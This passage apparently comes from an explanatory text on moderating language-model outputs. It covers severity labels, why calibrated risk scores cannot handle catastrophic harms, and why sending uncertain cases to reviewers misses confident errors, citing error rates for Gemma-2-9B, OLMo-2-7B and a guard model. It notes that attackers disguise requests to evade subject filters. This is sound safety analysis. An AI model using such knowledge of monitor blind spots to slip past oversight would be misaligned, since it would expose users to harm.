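Reviewers can also record the severity of a response instead of a yes or no. When the operator moves the cutoff, it can then recompute all past outcomes from the stored labels and rebuild the tallies immediately. But if the new policy forbids something that reviewers never had to look for, such as a new category of personal data, someone has to reread a sample of the old responses.

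### Irreversible harm

Calibration gives a missed mild insult the same weight as missed instructions that help someone kill many people. If a score of 0.001 is calibrated, about one in every 1,000 responses with that score is harmful, and the other 999 don't reduce the harm it causes.

If a miss is a million times as bad as a wrongful block, the operator should lower the threshold to block every response with a risk above about one in a million. No practical scorer can estimate risks that small. One with 100 equal buckets puts every risk from 0 to 1 percent in the same bucket. Such estimates are just as hard to check. If reviewers label $n$ randomly chosen responses and find none harmful, they can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only harm rates above about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million labels, and the result would apply only to the traffic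 sampled.

Sending uncertain cases to people reduces the number of errors but misses those the model makes with confidence. Hu found that Gemma-2-9B had an error rate of 17.3 percent on all items and 8.4 percent on the half on which it was most confident. For OLMo-2-7B, the rates were 32.2 and 24.7 percent. Faulkner and colleagues had to set aside at least about two thirds of a guard model's decisions to bring the error rate among the rest down to 10 percent. Even these reduced error rates would be far too high if a single error could be catastrophic.

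For harms of this kind, an operator can choose cases for review by subject instead of by score. If one response in a thousand touches on a particularly dangerous subject, reviewers have to check 1,000 responses in a million before users see them, which is feasible for many services. The filter that recognises the subject can also fail, and an attacker will try to disguise the request. Some protection therefore has to come from outside moderation, for instance from withholding the data or tools the language model would need to cause the harm.
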